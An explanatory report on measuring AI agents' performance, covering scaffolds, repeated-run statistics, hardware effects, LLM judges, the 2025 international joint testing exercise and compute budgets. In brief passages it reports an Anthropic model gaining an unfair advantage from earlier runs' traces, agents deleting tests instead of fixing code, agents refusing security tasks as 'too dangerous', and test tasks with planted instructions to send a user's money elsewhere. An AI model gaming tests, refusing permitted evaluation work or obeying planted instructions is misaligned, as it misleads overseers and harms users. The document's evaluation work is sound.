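# Evaluating AI Agents over Time: Why Measurement Is Hard and How the US and UK Government Institutes Approach It

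## What is an AI agent evaluation?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps towards a goal. For example, an agent asked to fix a crashing program reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and decides what to do next, sometimes for hours. An AI agent evaluation tests such a system by giving it a task in a controlled environment and checking what it achieved. Developers use the results to decide what to release, and businesses use them to choose between products. Governments want to know, among other things, whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network.

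Experts at a Washington workshop did not agree on what separates an agent from a chatbot, according to Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, who also suggest treating agency as a matter of degree. Some definitions are based on tool use, older ones on the capacity to perceive, plan and act, and others require the system to keep learning. Evaluators need a firmer definition, and the government institutes have more or less settled on one. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), who include staff of the British and American institutes, define an agent in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* as a system that uses tools, runs in a loop and decides for itself how to accomplish a task. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, uses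 almost the same wording.

### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that supplies prompts, tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The tools may include a web browser, a file editor or a program that runs code. When the model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output to the model, which then writes the next command. This repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. The environment is whatever the tools act on, such as a folder of code or a customer database. For a test, evaluators usually run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment from which the agent's actions cannot reach other systems.

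Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a developer's guide to building such tests, explains that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold together. A score therefore applies to that combination, though published results often name only the model.

In older, simpler tests of language models, a program compared the model's answers with an answer key. An agent changes its environment as it works, so an early mistake can ruin the steps that follow. Two agents can also reach the same correct result in different ways. An agent's final message is poor evidence of what it did. In Anthropic's example, an agent that books travel may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the evaluator checks whether a reservation exists in the database.

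*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, and grades each attempt by the state of the records afterwards. In 81% of about 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models, the agent had changed some record and ended with a tidy final message. An evaluator who read only the last message, or only checked that the agent had taken some action, would have passed most of the failures.

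### An invented example, from instructions to score

Suppose an online shop has a small program that tells customers when their parcels will arrive. (This example and its numbers are invented.) The program has a bug, and the evaluators write these instructions for the agent: "Orders placed after 5 p.m. on Fridays show a Sunday delivery date. The courier does not work on Sundays. Correct this, and leave all other delivery dates as they are."

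The evaluators copy the shop's code into a sandbox with a command line, a file editor and no internet connection. They cap the agent's reading and writing at one million tokens, the chunks of text in which models process language. The agent lists the files, opens the one that calculates dates and changes a line. It runs the shop's existing tests and finds that its change has also moved the Saturday orders. It tries again, the tests pass, and it reports that it has fixed the fault. One attempt by an agent at one task is called a run. The transcript records every message, tool call and result in the run.

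A grading program then runs 43 tests, hidden from the agent, on the code the agent left. Three of the tests fail on the original, faulty program and the other 40 pass. The run counts as a success only if all 43 pass, so the agent has to fix the fault without breaking anything else. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems, works on the same principle.

To interpret the result, the evaluators also need a human baseline, which records how often skilled people succeed at the same task and how long they take. They hire six programmers who have never seen the code and give them the same folder and instructions. Five succeed, typically in about 40 minutes. The evaluators now know that the task is possible and roughly how much work it takes. Such times are also used to measure progress between model generations. But the baseline depends on the evaluators' choices, and six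 students without internet access would have produced a different one. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK institute's account of its first year of testing, lists several of these choices: how expert the people are, how long they have, whether they may use the internet and whether they are given a reason to try hard.

Real evaluations have the same parts, but more of them. Dubois and colleagues describe one that uses Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string of text called the "flag". They ran the agent ten times on each puzzle, for a total of 400 runs. In each run, the agent could execute commands and Python code in a container and use up to 2.5 million tokens. It succeeded if it submitted the right flag. They told the agent that it was solving security tasks, but not that it was being evaluated.

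Reading transcripts is tedious but worthwhile, because a score alone doesn't show why an agent failed. The agent may have lacked the skill, or a tool may have been broken. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* mentions thousands of transcripts, many equivalent to dozens of pages of text, and describes a systematic check of 6,390.

### From one run to many

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Evaluators therefore repeat the run, each time from a fresh copy of the environment, because anything left over from earlier runs can affect the result. Anthropic, for example, found that its own model gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by looking through traces left by earlier attempts.

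The simplest summary is the pass rate, the share of runs that the scoring rule counts as successes. If the agent repairs the delivery program in *c* of *n* runs, then

pass rate = c / n

Two further numbers answer different questions. Let *p* be the agent's chance of success in a single run of a task, and suppose that the runs are independent. Then over *k* runs,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

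chance of success every time = p^k

Researchers write the first as "pass@k" and the second as "pass^k". *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, proposed pass^k because pass@k, already standard for code generation, did not suit customer service. A programmer can run ten candidate solutions and keep the one that works, but an airline cannot offer a passenger ten attempts at changing a booking.

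If an agent succeeds in 80% of runs and the runs are independent, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs (1 − 0.2^5), but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five (0.8^5). Both figures are correct, so the same agent could be presented as nearly perfect or as unreliable, depending on which one is reported.

The right measure of how dangerous an agent is will usually be its chance of succeeding at least once over many attempts. An agent that breaks into a certain kind of network in only 5% of runs has a 99.4% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred independent runs. This assumes that repeated attempts take few resources and that a failure does not alert the defenders. If a failure does alert them, the single-run success rate is closer to the real risk. Dependability is better measured by the chance of succeeding every time. An agent that handles 99% of refunds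 correctly has only a 37% chance of handling a hundred refunds in a day without an error.

Evaluators never observe *p* itself. They have, say, 8 successes in 10 runs, and the usual 95% interval around that result stretches from about 49% to 94%. Raise both ends to the fifth power and the chance of five straight successes could be anything from 3% to 75%. Claims about dependability need many more runs than claims about averages. There is also a smaller, technical problem: raising the observed rate to a power gives an answer that is on average too high. Yao and colleagues avoid this by counting combinations. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, they estimate

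at least one success in k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

success in all k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and then average over the tasks. With 8 successes in 10 runs and *k* = 5, the second formula gives 56/252, or 22%, where the shortcut would have given 33%.

Averaging over tasks also hides how consistent an agent is. Two agents could each score 80% on the same ten tasks, one with an 80% chance of success on every task and the other always succeeding at eight tasks and never at the other two. Over five runs, the first agent would have a 33% chance of getting a given task right every time, while the second would do so on eight of the ten tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mainly criticize average scores for not distinguishing agents that fail predictably from those that fail at random. They propose scoring consistency on each task as (2p − 1)^2,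 where p is the agent's success rate on that task. The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The first agent would score 0.36 on each task.

Both types of agent exist. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times with each model, and four of the strongest came out like this:

| Model | Pass rate | Tasks passed at least once in 20 runs | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
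|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 (79%) | 241 (48%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 (91%) | 128 (25%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 (71%) | 231 (46%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 (94%) | 68 (13%) |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass rate, but they differ in consistency. Astra mostly succeeds at a task every time or never, while Kimi-K3 solves nearly every task at least once and few of them consistently. Kimi-K3 solved at least 116 of the 147 tasks that Astra never solved, so most of those tasks were possible. Astra is the better choice for a company that wants an agent to handle its refunds, but Kimi-K3's results matter more for judging what a model might achieve with enough attempts.

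### Capability, propensity and impact

Capability is what an agent can do. To measure it, evaluators have to get the best performance out of the model, which they call elicitation. AISI lists the main methods: rewriting the prompts, adjusting the model's settings, training it further on similar tasks, bypassing its safeguards and building a better scaffold. One genuine success shows that the agent can do the task, but a failure may only mean that nobody found the right prompt. AISI said its own elicitation efforts had a long way to go before it could claim to reach a model's full capability.

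Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if evaluators refine their prompts on the same tasks they use for the reported results. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. It recommends splitting the tasks beforehand, so that evaluators explore with a handful, tune on perhaps 70 to 80%, and keep the rest unseen until the final measurement.

Propensity is what an agent tends to do when nobody is pushing it. One example is how often an agent given the faulty delivery program deletes an inconvenient test instead of repairing the code. Heavy elicitation would ruin this measurement, because the agent has to meet the situation as an ordinary user would present it. Propensity is easy to confuse with capability. When Dubois and colleagues saw unexpectedly low scores on their security puzzles, they read the transcripts and found agents declining key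 steps as "too dangerous". Those refusals make the score too low as a measure of whether the agent could carry out an attack, but they are exactly what a evaluator should count when measuring whether it would.

Impact is what happens when people use the system, such as whether the shop's programmers deliver correct repairs sooner with the agent than without it. One way to measure this is an uplift study, which compares people doing a task with AI to people doing it with existing tools such as internet search. A capable agent may bring little uplift if its users ask for the wrong thing or ignore good advice. For this reason, AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, and used human studies to learn what level of capability should cause concern. Tabassi and colleagues would also include effects on organisations and the economy, which cannot be observed in a sandbox.

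### Who runs the evaluations

Developers test their own agents earlier and more often than anyone else, but they also have products to sell. Independent nonprofits, firms and university groups test agents too. A prominent example is METR, an American nonprofit that measures what agents can do on their own. Government institutes are the third kind of evaluator. AISI argues that outsiders can verify a company's claims without the company's conflicts of interest, and that a state body can bring national-security expertise to choosing and designing tests. AISI did not think the science was mature enough for anyone to certify a system as safe.

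The two institutes most relevant here have both changed their names. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and kept the initials AISI. The American one, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the summer of 2025. Officials told MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, that the change reflected an emphasis on innovation and security. The institute has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026.

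## Why does the same agent score differently in different settings?

An agent's score depends on its model, but also on the scaffold, the wording of the task, the computer that runs the test, the language, the grader and luck. Several of these can change a score by more than the few points between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The best evidence comes from evaluators who changed one factor and kept the rest the same.

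### Scaffolds, prompts and tools

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. On two of the benchmarks, it compared a scaffold built for that benchmark with a generalist scaffold that used the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

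On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, the better scaffold depended on the model. Claude models did better with BrowserUse, and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. An evaluator who used either scaffold for every model would have favoured one company's models. Kapoor and colleagues also report that one agent on this benchmark cost $1,577 to test and another cost $171, though their scores differed by only two percentage points. The two agents used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

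Sometimes the scaffold and the benchmark give agents conflicting instructions. AssistantBench, another web test, requires agents to return a blank if they cannot find an answer. The scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues used with it instructed agents to return an answer anyway and set a separate marker to "false". Some models then explained in the answer field why they were abstaining, which lowered their scores.

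An agent's score also depends on how its instructions are worded. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of every task in two benchmarks, and compared 15 models' accuracy on the paraphrases with their accuracy on the originals. In a second test, they made tool calls fail 20% of the time, and in a third, they changed the names and data formats that the tools used. Most models handled the tool failures and unfamiliar formats well, but many did noticeably worse on the paraphrases. The newest models tested, from the first half of 2026, were somewhat less affected by the rewording. If an evaluator writes only one version of the instructions, another wording might therefore have given a different score.

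### Hardware and hosting

An agent that writes and runs programs needs memory and processing power, and its score can depend on how much the evaluator provides. Engineers at Anthropic noticed this when their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* explains that the benchmark recommends an amount of memory for each task. Anthropic's system shut down any container that exceeded this amount even briefly, while the leaderboard's provider allowed short overruns.

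The engineers then ran the benchmark under six resource limits with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks:

| Resource limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | (baseline) |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Increasing memory up to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes, and most of the runs that would have crashed failed anyway. Beyond that, the agent could succeed with approaches that had previously needed too much memory. On a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some language models began by installing a large set of standard data-science packages, and under the strict limit they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed very little memory. The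 memory limit therefore partly determined which approach scored well.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Giving agents five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher cut-off, set so that scores at the two differ by no more than noise. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until evaluators document and match their setups. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, and the company has not rigorously tested others.

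Some tasks may not run. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues. An agent that solves 70% of those 477 would score 67% if the evaluators counted the missing 23 as failures. The model itself may also change. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap the model behind an unchanged name without notice, and that services that resell access may supply compressed versions of it.

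### The joint exercise of 2025

In 2025, government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, together with the European Commission, jointly tested agents as members of the network behind the NAAIMES guidance. The United States is also a member but is not listed as a participant, although its institute had created the version of Cybench that the others used. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The participants kept the models anonymous because they were more interested in testing methods than in particular models.

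Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It tested two models, a larger closed one (A) and a smaller open-weight one (B), in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Each language had 156 tasks with simulated tools. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests with a trap, such as a file with a planted instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were innocent but easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contains a password. An agent passed a task if a person fluent in the language judged that it had behaved safely.

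Model A passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. Model B passed between 14% and 35% and averaged 23%. English scored slightly higher overall, but only because of Model A. The participants found no consistent ranking of languages across the types of risk.

It is hard to know how much of that spread is due to language. With 156 tasks and one run on each, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Each language also had its own graders, some stricter than others. Translation caused problems too, because a translator might change a name in the task but not in the tool the agent had to use. The pass rate also mixed safety with competence, because an agent that could not operate the tools failed the innocent but risky tasks. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks.

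UK AISI led the other strand, on cybersecurity. With the EU's AI Office and Australia, it ran two open-weight models, E and F, on Cybench and on InterCode, an easier set of 79 tasks. Colleagues from Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. The testers ran each model ten times on each task in the baseline setting, then varied one setting at a time: the prompt, the available tools, the token budget, the number of attempts and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

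Most of these changes made little difference, and the choice of benchmark mattered more than any setting. Asking the agents to reason step by step had no significant effect. Neither did removing either the Python tool or the shell tool, even though the prompt still listed both. Scaffold design may still matter, however. The two tools can do much of the same work, so an agent that lost one could use the other. On Cybench, both models succeeded so rarely that a worse setting could hardly lower their scores.

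Temperature affected only one of the models. Seah and colleagues report that Model E did worse at higher temperatures while Model F did not, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, reports the reverse. Either way, a temperature that suits one model can lower another's performance. UK AISI therefore recommends trying several settings on a handful of tasks before a full evaluation.

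The testers also recommended looking for faults in the environment. The agents had run into faults such as missing files on 13% to 40% of the cybersecurity tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved another way, but weaker models may not have found it. The fraud strand had a similar problem with simulated tools that did not behave like the real ones. Its version of GitHub's search did not accept the usual search commands, but agents kept typing them. Unrealistic tools can also reveal to agents that they are being tested, and a few agents remarked that they were in a simulation.

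### Automated judges

People cannot read every transcript in a large evaluation, so evaluators often have another language model grade the runs. The joint exercise tested how well this works by having two judge models, Model C and Model D, grade the same runs as human graders. Depending on the language, Model C's grades differed from the human grades on 15% to 36% of tasks, and Model D's on 23% to 41%. According to UK AISI, the averages were about 23% for Model C and 28% for Model D.

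People passed only about 35% of the runs, so a judge that failed every run without reading it would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time. The judge models did only somewhat better.

In one task, the judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In others, the agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The human graders failed it for what it had already done, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. Such errors mostly made agents look safer than they were. In Mandarin, though, both judges were stricter than people, and they disagreed with people most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If only these judges had graded the agents, some of the differences in scores between languages would have come from the judges rather than the agents. The human graders also disagreed with each other over some cases, such as sending a patient's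 details to a doctor without removing the name.

The judges' instructions need testing as well. The organisers rewrote the first version because it listed only ways to fail, which led the judges to flag some successful runs. France noticed that the prompt also made the judges work out whether each task was malicious, which the testers already knew, and tried a version without that step.

A judge can still be useful if evaluators measure its errors and correct for them. One method, which NAAIMES suggests, is prediction-powered inference. The judge grades every run, people grade a random sample, and the evaluator adjusts the judge's average by the difference found in the sample:

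corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on all runs + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the sample

Suppose the judge passes 60% of 1,000 runs. People grade 100 of them at random, and their pass rate on those is 8 points lower than the judge's. The corrected estimate is 52%, and its error bar has to include the uncertainty in the 8-point difference, which was measured on only 100 runs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes running statistics directly on raw judge scores, or reporting no uncertainty at all, as the status quo. An error bar computed from raw scores may be narrow and still miss the true pass rate, because grading more runs doesn't remove a judge's leniency. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* offers another approach, a statistical framework that estimates the judge's reliability while answering the evaluator's research question.

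### Chance between runs

An agent's score can vary between runs even when the setting stays the same. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. They found that a score based on one run of each task, which is what most papers report, would vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. Reported improvements from new methods are often only two or three points, so some of them may be noise.

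Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely next word, does not remove the variation. Rabanser and colleagues explain that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, and during a long run everything after that word may change too.

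Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found low consistency in all 15 models. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Some newer models may be more consistent. In tests by Li and colleagues, on most tasks, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded every time or failed every time.

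### A worked error bar

Repeating runs reduces the effect of chance, but evaluators can easily overestimate how much they have learned. Suppose the evaluators of the delivery program now have 20 repair tasks and run the agent ten times on each. (These numbers are invented.) The agent succeeds every time on 8 tasks, five times out of ten on another 8, and never on the remaining 4. That makes 120 successes in 200 runs, or 60%.

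The textbook formula treats the 200 runs as independent:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 6.8 points

This gives a 95% interval from 53% to 67%. But the runs are not independent evidence about repair tasks in general. Once the agent has repaired the same program three times, a fourth success tells the evaluators almost nothing about whether it could repair a different one. For a claim about other tasks, they have 20 observations, one per task, each of them an average of ten runs. The standard deviation of those 20 averages is 0.384, so

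margin for tasks like these = 1.96 × 0.384 / √20 = 17 points

and the interval runs from 43% to 77%. (With so few tasks, a stricter calculation would make it slightly wider still.)

If the evaluators care only about these 20 tasks, the differences between tasks are no longer a source of error. All that remains is chance within each task, and only the 8 tasks with mixed results show any. Writing *p* for the success rate on a task, *n* for the runs per task and *T* for the number of tasks,

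margin for these tasks = 1.96 × √(sum of p(1 − p) / (n − 1)) / T = 4.6 points

The textbook margin of 6.8 points is therefore too wide for a claim about these tasks, where the margin is 4.6 points, and far too narrow for a claim about others like them, where it is 17. Ten times as many runs would shrink the 4.6-point margin to about 1.5, but the 17-point margin only to 16. Doubling the number of tasks would reduce the 17-point margin to 12. In the joint exercise, too, going from five attempts per task to ten barely reduced the uncertainty.

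### What the hierarchical models estimate

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Most published scores are not labeled as one or the other. NIST notes in its summary that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

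The report recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other sciences. In its simplest form, the chance *p* that a system succeeds at a task depends on the system's ability and the task's difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The logarithm of the odds can take any value, so the model can add and subtract abilities and difficulties without predicting a chance of success below 0% or above 100%. An agent with an ability of 0.4 has a 60% chance of success on a task of average difficulty (0), a 17% chance on a task of difficulty 2 and a 92% chance on one of difficulty −2. The model treats the tasks' difficulties as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width, which indicates how much another set of tasks might have changed the score.

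NIST applied the method to 22 language models on three question-and-answer benchmarks. The method gave narrower error bars for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it requires an extra assumption about how question difficulty is distributed, which evaluators can partly check against the data. It also separates inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. Models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. They were consistent on each table problem but did much better on some than on others. The logic questions were more alike in difficulty, but models answered each one less consistently. The average scores don't show this difference, even though the two cases call for different remedies.

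UK AISI's software for the same purpose, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), adds further levels. It places runs within tasks, tasks within subject areas and subject areas within broader domains, and estimates all the levels together. Each estimate also uses information from related estimates, which statisticians call partial pooling. If an agent succeeds in all three runs of a task, the raw estimate for that task is 100%. Partial pooling moves it towards the average for similar tasks, but the adjustment shrinks as more runs are added.

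In one HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers would give an overall score of about 78%, mainly because the reasoning tests had more questions. HiBayES estimates overall performance to be roughly midway between the two domain scores, with a wide interval because two domains provide little evidence about performance in a third.

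The "Bayes" in the name refers to the starting assumptions, called priors, which the software updates with the data. Critics object that the choice of priors is subjective. Luettgau and colleagues answer that it is at least explicit, so others can challenge it. Their rule for comparing two models is more doubtful. They treat the models as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. But an interval can be wide because the evaluators made few runs, and a wide interval will often contain a narrow one even when the models differ.

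Agents often succeed at a task every time or never, so the statistical analysis needs one more adjustment. UK AISI's *HiBayES* summary reports this pattern on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, and found that a statistical model that allowed for the extra spread fitted the data better. A later paper, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared four ways of computing error bars. Methods that ignored the grouping of runs gave biased estimates and could produce false differences between AI models. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of the cluster bootstrap, a simpler method that resamples whole groups of results.

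### When to stop running

Extra runs cost money, and a single task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. Evaluators usually decide in advance to run every task the same number of times, which wastes runs on tasks whose result is already clear. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* presents optstop, a UK AISI tool that identifies during the evaluation where more runs are worthwhile.

After each batch of results, a hierarchical model updates its estimates and their uncertainty. The tool keeps sampling where the uncertainty is large and stops where an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It bases this decision on the estimate's precision rather than its value, because evaluators who stop as soon as a score looks good tend to report scores that are too high. *Knowing When to Stop* reports that the tool removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs in an illustrative evaluation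 with 200 items and ten runs of each.

The main danger is missing rare successes. An agent that succeeds in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of failing its first ten (0.95^10), and under a careless rule those ten failures would count as proof that it cannot do the task. That is a serious mistake if the task is breaking into a network. The tool therefore samples more cautiously when scores are close to zero.

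Tasks also have to run in random order, since otherwise the early results might all come from the easier tasks. UK AISI suggests trying the tool first on a completed evaluation, then alongside a full evaluation to see what it would have saved, and only then letting it stop runs.

### Would a standard setting solve the problem?

Evaluators can standardise the setting by giving every agent the same scaffold, prompts, hardware and grader. Any remaining difference in scores should then come from the model or from chance. This works well for hardware and grading, because score differences caused by a crashed container or a change of grader aren't informative.

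Scaffolds and prompts are harder to standardise. On Online Mind2Web, using the same scaffold for every model would have made the scores comparable, but it would have understated the abilities of whichever company's models it did not suit. A fixed temperature has the same problem. NAAIMES says that evaluators should always grade outputs in the same way, but that how far they standardise how agents produce them should depend on the question. A company choosing a model for its existing software should test every candidate in that software. A government asking whether a model could help an attacker needs to know what the model can do in a scaffold that suits it, because attackers can choose their own.

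Adapting the setting to each model brings back the risk of tuning on the test. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 25 tasks, whichever of ten prompts it is given. The best-scoring prompt will typically reach about 65% by luck alone. To deal with this, UK AISI added a protocol for elicitation experiments to its *Science of Evaluations* series in July 2025. NAAIMES drew on the protocol for its own guidance, which it wrote for simpler automated tests, but it thinks most of the guidance also applies to agents.

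The evaluators first write down what they want to measure and, ideally, how they will analyse it. They divide the tasks into the three sets described earlier. On the exploratory set of two to five tasks, they read the model's output closely for unclear instructions or refusals. They also check that the results roughly match the developer's published ones, since a large gap may mean that the provider is serving a degraded version. On the tuning set, they change the prompts, the reasoning effort or other settings, and record what they changed, why, and what happened, including the attempts they abandoned. Then they fix the configuration and run it on the evaluation set. The number of tasks in the tuning set matters more than its share of the total, so a very large benchmark can set aside a smaller share for tuning.

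The protocol makes it possible to tell whether each model had a fair chance, but it cannot make the chances equal. If evaluators spend a month adapting the scaffold to one model and an afternoon adapting it to another, the held-out tasks will accurately measure how well each performs after unequal preparation. Evaluators who want to compare models should therefore report the effort spent on each model along with its score. If they have the resources, they should report two scores for each model, one in a common scaffold and one in the best scaffold they could find for it.

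## How much does the compute budget change the result?

Two evaluators using the same model, scaffold and tasks can get different scores if one stops its runs earlier. Evaluators end a run after a set number of tokens or turns (a turn is one model output and the scaffold's response), or after a set time or cost. Otherwise, an agent that is no longer making progress could run up a bill for days. A common cap also makes scores easier to compare. *CT0* (2026), which presents a cybersecurity model, fixes and publishes its budget, on the grounds that a score without one "measures the budget as much as the model".

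A token budget runs out faster than its size suggests because the model usually rereads the whole history of the run at each turn, and evaluators often count the tokens it reads as well as those it writes. Once the history is 100,000 tokens long, ten more turns use up a million tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that compute caps had little effect on results until late 2025 because agents stalled early. They lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly, so a bigger budget mostly raised the cost of a run without improving the result. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) suggests that the cause lies in how the models were trained. The first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, improved with more tokens only up to about the largest amount they had used on a task in training.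 Some newer models keep improving far beyond that amount. But developers don't publish how much compute they spend on each training task, so outsiders can't confirm this explanation.

### What happened when AISI raised the caps

For the March study, AISI and Irregular, a security company, each ran some of their private cyber tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI used compaction to keep such long runs going, which means the scaffold replaces the older part of the history with a summary, and Irregular did something similar.

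Both older and newer models solved more tasks with larger budgets, and the newer ones gained more. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only after the token cap rose from 10 million to 50 million. AISI cautions that the samples were too small to determine exact success rates and that the results covered only cyber tasks.

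AISI extended the work to other fields in *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by AISI staff, describes the design. The researchers tested three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5 models on five benchmarks, and reused AISI's cyber results for comparison. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five runs, the scaffold told the agent whether each submitted answer was correct, and in the other five it only acknowledged receiving the answer. Agents could submit up to 999 answers. A run ended when the budget ran out, when an agent that received feedback got the task right, or when a judge model found that the agent was repeating itself.

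AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. It reports about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, where one of the benchmarks stopped at 5 million tokens. AISI does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. McFadyen and colleagues started from the budgets that published evaluations typically use, and the software gains they report look much smaller. The last column below, calculated from the other three, shows the gain for each tenfold increase in tokens.

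| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
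| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that larger budgets would raise scores on the two software benchmarks little further. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but the Terminal-Bench score rose little mainly because the budget grew by only about a third. The score was climbing almost as steeply as FrontierMath's. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from 12 problems and varied widely between models.

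More compute made almost no difference on HealthBench, where all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and that a medical conversation offers little to check. However, the agents had no tools, and nearly all the runs ended long before 10 million tokens because the agent kept repeating its answer. The result therefore doesn't rule out gains from a scaffold that let agents use the extra tokens productively, such as by searching the medical literature.

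A run counted as a success if any submitted answer was correct, even if the agent couldn't tell which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when agents learned whether their answers were correct and 8.3 points when they didn't. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The more generous rule suits hacking, because an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked, but it is less suitable for medical advice.

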